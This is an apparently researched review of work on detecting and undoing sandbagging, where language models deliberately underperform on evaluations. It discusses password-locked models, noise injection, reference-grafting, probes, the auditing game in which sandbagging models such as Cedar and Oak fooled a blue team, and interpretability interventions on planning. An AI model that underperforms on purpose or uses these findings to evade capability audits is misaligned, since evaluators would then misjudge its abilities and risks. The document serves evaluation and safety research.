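*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. The ability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know any prompt that works. A password is a reasonable prompt because a meaningless string can't teach a model to program.

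The experimenters locked models on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. Without the password, the models answered about as badly as a much smaller model. The experimenters then fine-tuned them on good answers, again without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the letter of the correct option contains so little information. Training on one subject also tended to unlock the others, even when each subject had its own password.

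Fine-tuning worked less well without good answers to train on. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, became better than Llama 7B but often remained far worse than they were with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they got. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers, recovered most of the performance on programming and code criticism. It did much worse on mathematics because the locked models produced hardly any correct solutions to reward.

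In 2025, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in a benchmark called the Elicitation Game. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities in that benchmark, although only fine-tuning worked on programming. Hofstätter's team had no success with steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs to push its output in some direction. They recommended fine-tuning.

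### Adding noise to the weights

A tester may not have the correct answers needed to fine-tune a model on demonstrations. Noise injection does not require them for training. The tester adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to each of the model's weights and tests the model. She then scales up the same random numbers, tests the model again, and plots the score against the size of the noise. She repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers, which researchers call a new seed.

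Random noise is very unlikely to add knowledge to a model, so it should only worsen the performance of a model that is already doing its best. A sandbagging model scores low because one process works out the answer and another suppresses it. If the noise breaks the suppression first, the score rises before it falls.

Suppose a model could get 80% on a test but holds its score down to 20%. A moderate amount of noise lowers the score it could get to 70%, but also stops the suppression on half of the questions. The expected score therefore rises to 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45%, and this rise is the trace of the hidden ability. Much more noise removes both the suppression and the ability, so the model can only guess.

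Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, looked for this rise in models of various architectures and sizes, some instructed to underperform and others trained to. Normal models got predictably worse as the noise increased, while sandbagging models unexpectedly improved. Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, underperformed in one setting without being told to, and noise brought out its full performance. Tice and colleagues call the rise a signal that works reliably on any model, but the results of later experiments were less favourable.

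A small replication, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and 350 grade-school word problems. The experimenter told the model to underperform and tried five noise levels with each of ten seeds. The score rose clearly for only some seeds. With some seeds, a little noise lowered the sandbagging model's score, but a larger amount of the same noise raised it.

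In the replication, the sandbagging model got its low score mostly by skipping the step-by-step working and just stating an answer. Its accuracy across runs was closely related to how often it did this, so the noise may have helped mainly by making the model write out its reasoning again. It would be risky to assume that noise also disrupts subtler sandbagging, such as working through a problem properly but making one deliberate mistake.

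If the trace appears for only some seeds, a tester has to try several, which also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each seed produces a rise with probability 0.3 in a sandbagging model and 0.02 in an honest one. The likelihood ratio for a rise from a single seed is 0.3/0.02 = 15. With ten independent seeds, the probability of at least one rise is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 0.97, in the sandbagging model and 1 − 0.98^10, or about 0.18, in the honest one. The tester misses very few sandbagging models this way, but the likelihood ratio for seeing at least one rise falls to about 5. She would do better to count the seeds that produce a rise than to report only the best one.

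In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried noise on four larger models that they had prompted to answer wrongly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, noise raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 27% to 56%. The score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from 47% to 46%. The score of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rose from 16.5% to an average of 41%, but varied by about 19 points between trials.

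Even a clear rise in score can mislead when the score starts below chance. On WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge, adding noise to Llama-3.3-70B raised its score from 14.5% to 24.7%. Guessing would give 25%, so noise that reduced the model to guessing could have had the same effect. The original 14.5% is better evidence of hidden knowledge because it is well below chance, unless the model lost points for another reason, such as the format of its answers.

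Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between the models' scores with and without the password, while noise recovered 0% to 3%. A tester who saw no improvement under noise would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether one of these models was sandbagging.

### Comparing honest and sandbagging runs

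Noise changes all the weights at random. If a tester can get a model to answer honestly at least some of the time, she can instead look for what changes inside it when it sandbags and intervene there.

Niyigaba and colleagues did this with attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They recorded the output of every head while a model answered 400 MMLU questions, once under an instruction to answer correctly and once under an incentive to answer wrongly. They linked two heads if their outputs varied together strongly from question to question, and sorted the heads into groups whose members had many links to each other. When the models had an incentive to answer wrongly, heads had fewer links to the rest of their own group. This held for all four models and all four sorting methods. As a share of the links a head could have, the drops were only 0.3 to 1.7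 percentage points, but rewording the instruction to answer correctly never changed that share by more than 0.24 points.

They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links in their group. This raised the models' scores more than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. Honest performance dropped by at most 1.25 points. Switching off the selected heads also made other methods work better. The sandbagging Llama-3.3-70B scored 20% on MMLU with five worked examples in its prompt, and 47% when the heads were also switched off.

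The results on password-locked models are harder to interpret. A version of the method that also trains a small set of numbers for the selected heads reached about 52% on two locked Mistral models, compared with about 16% with noise. But putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%. Prompting evidently works on these two models, so they are not a demanding test of more sophisticated methods.

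Le and colleagues obtained much larger effects with a method they call reference-grafting. They record a model's internal activity at some layer on a few dozen questions, both when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, and take the difference between the two averages. This difference defines a direction. While the model is sandbagging, they then change its activity at that layer as follows:

new h = h − (h·v)v + t v

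Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the activity, and v is the direction, scaled to have length 1. The product h·v measures how far the current activity lies along the direction, and t is the average of h·v when the model answers honestly. The formula replaces h·v with t and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Ordinary steering adds the same amount whatever the starting point, so it may not reach t.

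This difference matters because the lock works like a switch with a threshold. In a locked Qwen2.5-1.5B, the amount along the direction was −28 when the model was sandbagging and 68 when it had the password. Le and colleagues moved it gradually from one value to the other. Accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply about 61% of the way along, at a value of about 31. Setting the amount to zero moved it only 29% of the way, short of the threshold, and recovered about a quarter of the lost performance.

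On the eleven password-locked models, grafting at five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, while a random direction recovered almost nothing. The researchers insert the same values for every question, so the values cannot contain the answers. If inserting them raises a model's score from near zero to near its best, the knowledge must already have been in the model. A successful graft is therefore much better evidence of a latent capability than an improvement after long training, which might have taught the model something new.

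These results only partly contradict the Elicitation Game. Le and colleagues also tried grafting on password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and it recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two of them but only 44% on a third. So steering can work on multiple-choice questions if it sets the activity to the right value at the right layers. On programming, grafting recovered 92% or more of the gap in three models that specialise in code but only 39% in a general one. These were Le and colleagues' own locked models, which may have been easier to unlock.

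Grafting failed on circuit-broken models, a harder test case from the Elicitation Game. Additional training disrupts these models' internal activity whenever the password is missing. On one released model, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored only the letter of the chosen option. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

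In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) predicted where a graft should work. They compare the lock to a sticky note on an exam paper. Early layers write "sandbag" on the note, and a later layer reads it and commits the model to an answer. Wiping the note too early doesn't help, because another layer can write on it again, and wiping it after the model has committed to an answer is too late. A single-layer graft should therefore work only between the last writing and the first reading. Such grafts succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. They failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, where many layers rewrite the activity and leave no suitable gap.

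A more practical problem is getting the honest recordings. Le and colleagues made theirs by giving the locked models the password, but a tester who had the password would not need a graft. Two to five pairs of recordings are enough, and they can come from a harmless subject, since a direction found with school science questions also brought out withheld answers about biology and hacking. But a reference made without the password recovered only about 28% of the gap on the hazardous questions. A direction from a model told to sandbag also doesn't work on a model with a trained lock, so a tester can't get around the problem by telling a model to sandbag and reusing the direction she finds.

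Many of these locked models would also be easy to spot. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes a related way of editing a model's activity, which raised the average score of six locked models on easy four-option science questions from 5% to 85%, close to the 88% that fine-tuning achieved. Guessing would score about 25%, so anyone who saw a score of 5% would suspect that the model was avoiding the right answers. A more careful sandbagger would get an unremarkable score, and the tester would have to tell it apart from honest but weak models.

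### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, set up that situation with the research organisation FAR.AI and a researcher from the AI company Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two sandbagging and three honest. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them. The blue team could compare the five models with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest, but not with one another.

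Two of the red team's five models sandbagged, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. Both were password-locked, and each had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password on at least one test. The three honest models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had to score within five points of the models they were built from. Some of the five had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. Besides the hacking challenges, the tests were reasoning puzzles, programming tasks, very hard science questions and games of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

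The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase, when it could not train the models, and 80 on the second, when it could. After each phase, it estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one.

| Model | What it was | Probability after first phase | Probability after second phase |
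|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model honest without running any tests. In its first report, it even wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the thresholds for winning, but that would not explain why it suspected the wrong models.

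#### Transcripts and prompts

Much of the early effort went into reading the models' answers, partly with AI agents that looked for suspicious mistakes. Nobody found anything suspicious in Cedar's answers, which looked like those of an honest but weaker model. The agents did find many suspicious things in the honest models' answers. One agent argued that Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% on the science questions might be a deliberate attempt to look neither weak nor strong. Nobody had predicted that a sandbagging model would score close to 50%, and the agent could have explained many other scores as sandbagging too. Philosophers of science warn about this kind of accommodation, in which an explanation is fitted to a result that is already known.

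The most striking false positive was Yew, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that the blue team knew to be honest, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team gave it a 95% probability of sandbagging, even though its test results were the same as an honest model's. The team was suspicious only because it expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it read too much into ordinary failures, such as repeatedly running a command that had already failed.

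The blue team also tried to raise the scores with different prompts. It gave the models worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. The team thought a strange prompt might disrupt sandbagging but saw no reason it would help an honest model. But honest models often improved just as much, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than Yew. An improvement that is at least as common in honest models as in sandbagging ones has a likelihood ratio of 1 or less, so it should not have made the team more suspicious. The method succeeded only with Oak, which gained eight points on the hacking challenges and became the team's only correct answer in the first phase.

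#### Probes

The blue team had better evidence against Cedar but did not trust it. The team had trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to distinguish a model playing an honest character from one playing a dishonest one. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and no other model's scores rose as consistently. After the game, the researchers found that Cedar's scores fell when they supplied the password. The difference remained after they accounted for whether its answers were right, so the probes were not just detecting mistakes.

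The same probes also raised false alarms. Baobab's double negatives triggered them, and the blue team noticed this but had no good way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high because the team had compared them with scores from a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. On tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered, and nobody has explained why.

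The probes did not work at all on Oak, but the blue team noticed this in time. It told each model to sandbag and checked whether the probe scores rose as performance fell. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team ignored them. The check is useful because it tests whether the trace appears when a model is certainly sandbagging. It cannot show how often the trace appears in honest models. To measure that, the team would have needed many more models that it knew to be honest.

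#### Training on one demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution by Anthropic's model Claude Opus and measured how much the model's score improved. Cedar improved greatly on the tests where it had been sandbagging, and the improvement corresponded well to the amount of sandbagging. Training on one science question even raised its scores on the hacking challenges by 17 points and on tic-tac-toe by 41. The blue team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

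The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking challenge. It did train Oak on reasoning and programming, but Oak was not sandbagging on those tests, and the training had no effect on its hacking. The team took this as a sign of honesty and changed the one correct answer it had given in the first phase to a wrong one. When the researchers trained Oak on a hacking demonstration after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

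A single demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models, as long as it came from the test they were holding back on. Teaching models to stop refusing harmful requests had unlocked sandbagging models in earlier work, but it did not help with any of the models here.

Some honest models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the trusted Llama-3.1-8B gained ten on part of the reasoning test. Most models reached nearly 100% on tic-tac-toe, but this is weak evidence of hidden ability. The opponent always replied with the same moves, so a model could win by repeating the game in the demonstration.

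#### Noise, tested again

The researchers tried noise injection only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. For each test, they divided a model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. This improvement ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tests where it was not. Picking the best of several noisy scores tends to raise the ratio for any model, so a ratio slightly above 1 is not unusual. In models prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2.

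The ratios also varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.08. If they roughly followed bell curves, a ratio above 1.1 would occur on about 48% of the sandbagged tests and 21% of the others. Such a ratio would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which would raise the probability of sandbagging from 20% to about 37%. That is some evidence, but hardly enough to accuse a model of sandbagging. Testing many seeds and noise levels also takes a lot of computing on long tasks.

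The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. Some of the most active components in Cedar and Oak seemed to concern errors, hedging and refusal. But the most active component during the tests in the honest Llama-3.3-70B, from which the red team had made both models, seemed to concern refusing unethical requests, although the model was not refusing anything. A blue team that saw this could easily have suspected the honest model too.

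### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

To remove sandbagging, a tester only has to make sure that no model is still underperforming when she measures it. She can train every model on a demonstration and record the new score, and it doesn't matter if honest models improve too. But detecting sandbagging requires a result that is common in sandbagging models and rare in honest ones.

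Suppose 5 models out of 100 are sandbagging, and one demonstration clearly improves all 5 and a third of the other 95, or about 32. Only 5 of the 37 models that improve, or 14%, were sandbagging. The tester now has good estimates of what all 100 can do, but she still doesn't know which ones held back.

The size of the improvement also does not show whether a model is holding back. Oak gained about 35 points from the demonstration, but its password raised its score by only 13, so most of the gain cannot have come from undoing the lock. The demonstration may have taught Oak something about hacking or brought out an ability that even the password left unused, and either could happen in an honest model. Excess description length, which measures how much useful information a model takes from its training, might help detect such teaching, but it would not distinguish a sandbagging model from an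 honest one that had never shown its full ability.

Removing sandbagging is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous. But the AI Security Institute points out, in its summary of the game in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, that sandbagging may be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. A developer who trains it away without noticing it would miss that warning. Removal can also be impractical, because outside testers often cannot train the models they examine, and open-ended work such as research may have no perfect answer to use as a demonstration. Training on tests with clear answers does not always remove sandbagging on a different test, as Oak shows.

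### How trained test cases may differ from real sandbagging

A password-locked model underperforms because someone trained it to do so under a simple condition. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to work out when it was being tested, which abilities to conceal and how badly to perform. If it did this in its written reasoning, a tester might catch it by reading that reasoning. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom suggest that their models may have been unrealistically hard to detect for this reason. They also doubt that the models represented themselves as sandbagging, which may be why questioning them about it didn't work. In a practice game, the red team included a model it had trained using instructions to underperform. That model made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the blue team caught it.

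Real sandbagging could also be harder to remove. A model with a goal of its own might perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training and keep underperforming elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, it might never try the good answers that training is meant to reward. Password-locked models have no such strategy, so we can't infer from their quick recovery after one demonstration how a strategic model would respond.

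*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* used locked models, most of which had learned to answer, when given the password, like a separate model specially trained for the task, so the good behaviour may have been unusually easy to bring back. The experimenters had also added the lock only after the models' original training. To check whether this mattered, they trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The amounts were still small, but the comparison shows that how a model came to hold back an ability affects how easy the ability is to recover.

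Several other experiments also suggest that a likelihood ratio measured on one kind of sandbagging may be quite wrong for another. Noise roughly doubled the scores of models that were sandbagging on instruction but did little for password-locked ones. Le and colleagues found that grafting worked on models that had learned through reinforcement learning to answer wrongly when they seemed to be under evaluation. But when the training applied to freely written answers instead of a single letter, grafting failed in three of four usable runs. Noise did restore full performance in Mistral Large, which is closer to the case people worry about because nobody had told it to underperform. But one such model isn't enough to estimate how often noise would work on others.

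## Changing a model's internal states to test what it can do

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internal activity or weights, made to see how its output changes. Reference-grafting is one example, and adding noise to the weights is a cruder one. Researchers can also use interventions to test a hypothesis about how a model does a task. If the model reaches its answer through a certain internal step, altering that step should change the answer in a way they can predict.

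For example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised this answer, or it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. If it works out the state first, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California should make it give the capital of California, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this replacement in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and the model answered "Sacramento".

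The researchers first had to find where the model represents Texas. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model. This network has 30 million components called features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Tracing how the features influence one another suggested which steps the model takes. The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers treated these steps as hypotheses and tested them in the original model. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so the results could have contradicted the labels. For instance, suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes.

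### Reading information and changing it

The weakest evidence for an internal step is that a probe can read the relevant information from the model's activity. The evidence is stronger if changing that information changes the output, and stronger still if the output changes in the specific way the hypothesis predicts.

A probe can often read information that the model does not use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but producing them takes no planning. Training the probe can also create an apparent finding.

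Almost any large enough change to a model's internal activity affects what it writes, and researchers can predict the size of the effect. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) splits the effect of an edit into the three factors in its title. Predictions based on capacity closely matched how far edits of different strengths shifted a model's output probabilities. But predicting how much the output will change doesn't establish what the altered activity represents.

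The content of the new output is more informative. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The model gets the year partly by adding 36 to 59, the last two digits of the year before the journal began. Some of its features are active when it adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. If the model uses these features to get the year, replacing them with features for adding two numbers ending in 9 should give a year ending in 8. When the researchers made this change, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

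Suppose the change had only disrupted the sum, leaving all ten final digits equally likely. The digit would still have changed nine times out of ten, so a change alone is very weak evidence for the hypothesis. But it would have become an 8 only one time in ten. If the hypothesis makes an 8 almost certain, the likelihood ratio for this result is about 10.

Some edits have to be very strong to work. When a prompt asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, and the model gave a synonym in the right language. The synonym features came from an English prompt, so predicting that they would also work in French and Chinese was demanding. But the researchers had to make these features six times as active as in that prompt. An edit that strong may put the model in a state it never reaches on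 its own, so it is weaker evidence about what the model ordinarily does.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model outputs one token at a time, so a model writing verse might choose its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's researchers expected this and set out to show that Claude did not plan ahead.

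Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a poem, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both words and injected "green", using a feature from a different poem, the line made sense and ended in "green", but it no longer rhymed. The same edit had no effect at any other token they tried.

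If Claude had waited until the end of the line and then looked for a rhyme with "grab it", it would not have chosen "green". If the injected feature had only made Claude more likely to mention green things, the word should have turned up anywhere in the line. Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. For example, after a first line about moonlight, Claude originally wrote about "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

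Claude also adjusted the words before the rhyme to fit it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features led Claude to phrase the line differently, in a way that suited "habit".

Injecting a word into the model's internal states shows that the model can write towards that word. Suppressing a word is better evidence that the model was already using it, because the researchers only weaken something that the model produced by itself. The rabbit experiment included both. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some features, or Claude may not always plan.

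Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that in some models the rhyme can be read at the line break but has almost no effect there. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word in couplets written by Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. This result alone might have led them to conclude that all three models plan at the line break.

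They then ran each model on two first lines with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They copied the activity at one position from the second run into the first and counted how often the couplet took on the second rhyme. The percentages are for copying the activity at every layer:

| Model | Activity copied at the last word of the first line | Activity copied at the line break |
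|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, where copying a single layer's internal state produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Gemma's early layers, the edit worked at the last word of the first line, but from around layer 30 it worked at the line break instead. The other two models kept relying on the last word. Information about that word probably reaches the line break anyway, where a probe can find it even if nothing later in the model uses it.

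The controls make it unlikely that the edit merely disrupted the model. Replacing the last word's activity with zeros, or with activity from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the target rhyme. In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads. Copying the rhyme information through those heads alone produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while copying it through random sets of heads never did. However, Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% result is 48% to 78%.

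### Planning in smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen define planning more strictly. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to output that word later (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for it (backward planning).

The simplest test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the next word is "accountant". If the model has not yet selected "accountant", nothing in particular favors "an", and "a" is much more common in English. The test covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, plus a 32-billion-weight version whose internal states were not examined. Only the models with at least 14 billion weights succeeded consistently. The two smallest always chose "a", and those in between improved with size.

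The smaller models failed even when they could work out the coming word. In a similar test, a model reads that there were five dogs and four went away, and has to continue with "is" because one dog remains. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Even the models that did badly had features for the coming word, such as "accountant". When a model had chosen correctly, Hanna and Ameisen switched these features off, and "an" became less probable. When a model had failed, they made the features five times as active, and "an" became much more probable, including in the versions with 4 and 8 billion weights. Boosting random features did not help. So these two models had much of what they needed to choose "an", but too little of it was active. They had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they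 succeeded.

This looks like a latent capability, but the researchers helped the models by using the correct word to find the planning features to boost. They did not supply the connection between "accountant" and "an". They checked whether the "accountant" features simply raise the probability of "an" directly. Boosting these features while freezing all the others hurt as often as it helped. The boost therefore seems to work mainly through intermediate features for choosing an article, which the models had learned during training.

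The results on rhyme were less impressive. Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of its couplets. Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning in the larger models. When, at the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another, these models switched to the new rhyme up to 40% of the time.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the new line the model wrote after the edit. The model then completed both lines while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If it had written the new line to prepare for that rhyme, it should have completed that line with the rhyme more often than the original. It used the rhyme about equally often in both, so none of the five models showed strong backward planning of rhymes. The results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions leaned slightly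 towards backward planning. In a small minority of couplets, Qwen-3 14B also had an active feature for a word such as "night" just before it wrote "in the night".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, came to a different conclusion and call planning towards a rhyme universal. They studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen3 models. They took the second line a model had written, removed its last word, and had the model complete it without the first line. The first line sets the rhyme, so only the rest of the second line could lead the model to that rhyme. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance. When they steered a model towards another rhyme, the lines it wrote led to that rhyme instead.

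The disagreement may partly be about how much preparation counts as planning. A line ending in "in the night" would pass Maar and colleagues' test even if the model had prepared only the last three words. They found that in Gemma2 9B, the attention heads carrying the rhyme mostly affect words towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's edits may also have been incomplete, since their search found only some of the rhyme features.

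The two experiments also use different definitions of a plan. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in all their models by editing the internal state at the last word of the first line, but editing it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's. Editing the state at the last word alters the model's record of what it has to rhyme with, which any rhyming model needs whether it plans or not. The change in the later words is therefore better evidence of planning than the change in the rhyme.

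### Hidden abilities in image models during training

An earlier experiment on image generators used interventions to find out when a model acquires an ability. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small models to draw circles from a description of their size and colour. The training images included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to learn to vary size and colour separately.

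When given ordinary descriptions, models from some of the five training runs could draw small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and others never could. The experimenters also tested copies of the models from earlier in training. They edited the models' internal representation of the description by adding or subtracting the part that stood for a concept such as blue. With these edits, the models could draw small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour in the description worked from about the same point.

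Neither method worked on copies of the model from before that point. If the edit had supplied the ability to draw small blue circles, it should have worked on those copies too, so its later success must depend on something the model learned in the meantime. Few experiments on latent capabilities have such a good control, because it requires copies of the same model from just before and just after it acquired the ability.

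The models that failed with ordinary descriptions seem to have lacked a connection between the description and the ability. In training runs that eventually succeeded, the experimenters took the part of the finished model that processes descriptions and put it into earlier copies of the model. These copies could then draw small blue circles from ordinary descriptions, starting at about the same point in training as with the other methods.

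Park and colleagues found the same gap with photographs of celebrities. After two million training steps, one model still did not produce women wearing hats from ordinary prompts, but editing its internal states produced them from about 500,000 steps onward. The researchers suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly, before prompts can bring them out. Their evidence comes mainly from simple shapes, and real concepts are often harder to separate than size and colour.

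*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models. It compares a model's features on prompts that ask for a direct answer and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, then changes the features that differ. To guard against overfitting, the final test uses different questions from those used to choose the features.

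### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

In the experiments so far, researchers predicted what a model would do after an edit. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model would rather know how the unedited model will handle inputs unlike those already tested. Such inputs can also help decide between explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that might represent gender directly or might use a person's profession as a stand-in. Repeating the original analysis supports both explanations equally well, so the only way to choose between them is to test unfamiliar inputs for which they predict different results.

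In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could use a model's known internal steps to predict when it would answer correctly. They tested mainly one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks. In one task, the model must say whether a price lies between two limits. It checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and combines the results.

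Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model still computes these steps on a new question. Suppose the new question asks whether 8 lira is between 5 and 9 lira. The researchers already know that the model correctly answers no when asked whether $3 is between $5 and $9, since $3 is below the lower limit. They copy the result of the lower-limit check from the lira question into the dollar question. If the model did that check correctly for the lira question, the copied result means "above the lower limit". Since $3 is also below $9, the model should now answer yes to the dollar question. The researchers repeat this with several known questions. The more often the model answers as expected, the more confident they are that its answer to the new question is right.

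Value probing takes less compute. The researchers train a probe to recognise the possible results of a step, such as "above" and "below". If the probe gives one of these results a high probability, they predict that the model's answer is correct.

The researchers compared these methods with the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its answer, and with ordinary probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct. They again used AUROC, this time to measure how well the scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. On familiar price questions, an ordinary probe at the last word of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency from dollars to lira, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The model's confidence scored at most 0.631 on the lira questions.

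The probe had presumably learned to use information that correlated with correct answers on dollar questions but had little to do with how the model reached them. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of ten sets of unfamiliar questions, and it raised the average AUROC across all ten by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable. In a task about which of two people receives something, it scored 0.611 after the researchers changed the language of the names, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.997.

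Counterfactual simulation depends on a good account of the steps. The MMLU exam includes questions on international law and abstract algebra, which have little in common except the multiple-choice format. On familiar MMLU questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

A step in a model's computation can also affect the answer without helping to predict whether it will be right. Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that strongly influenced the output but were poor predictors of correctness on unfamiliar questions. They think the model computes these early steps easily, whether or not it later makes a mistake. If so, early steps succeed about as often before wrong answers as before right ones, so their success has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that the answer is correct.

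### Predictors that are not causes

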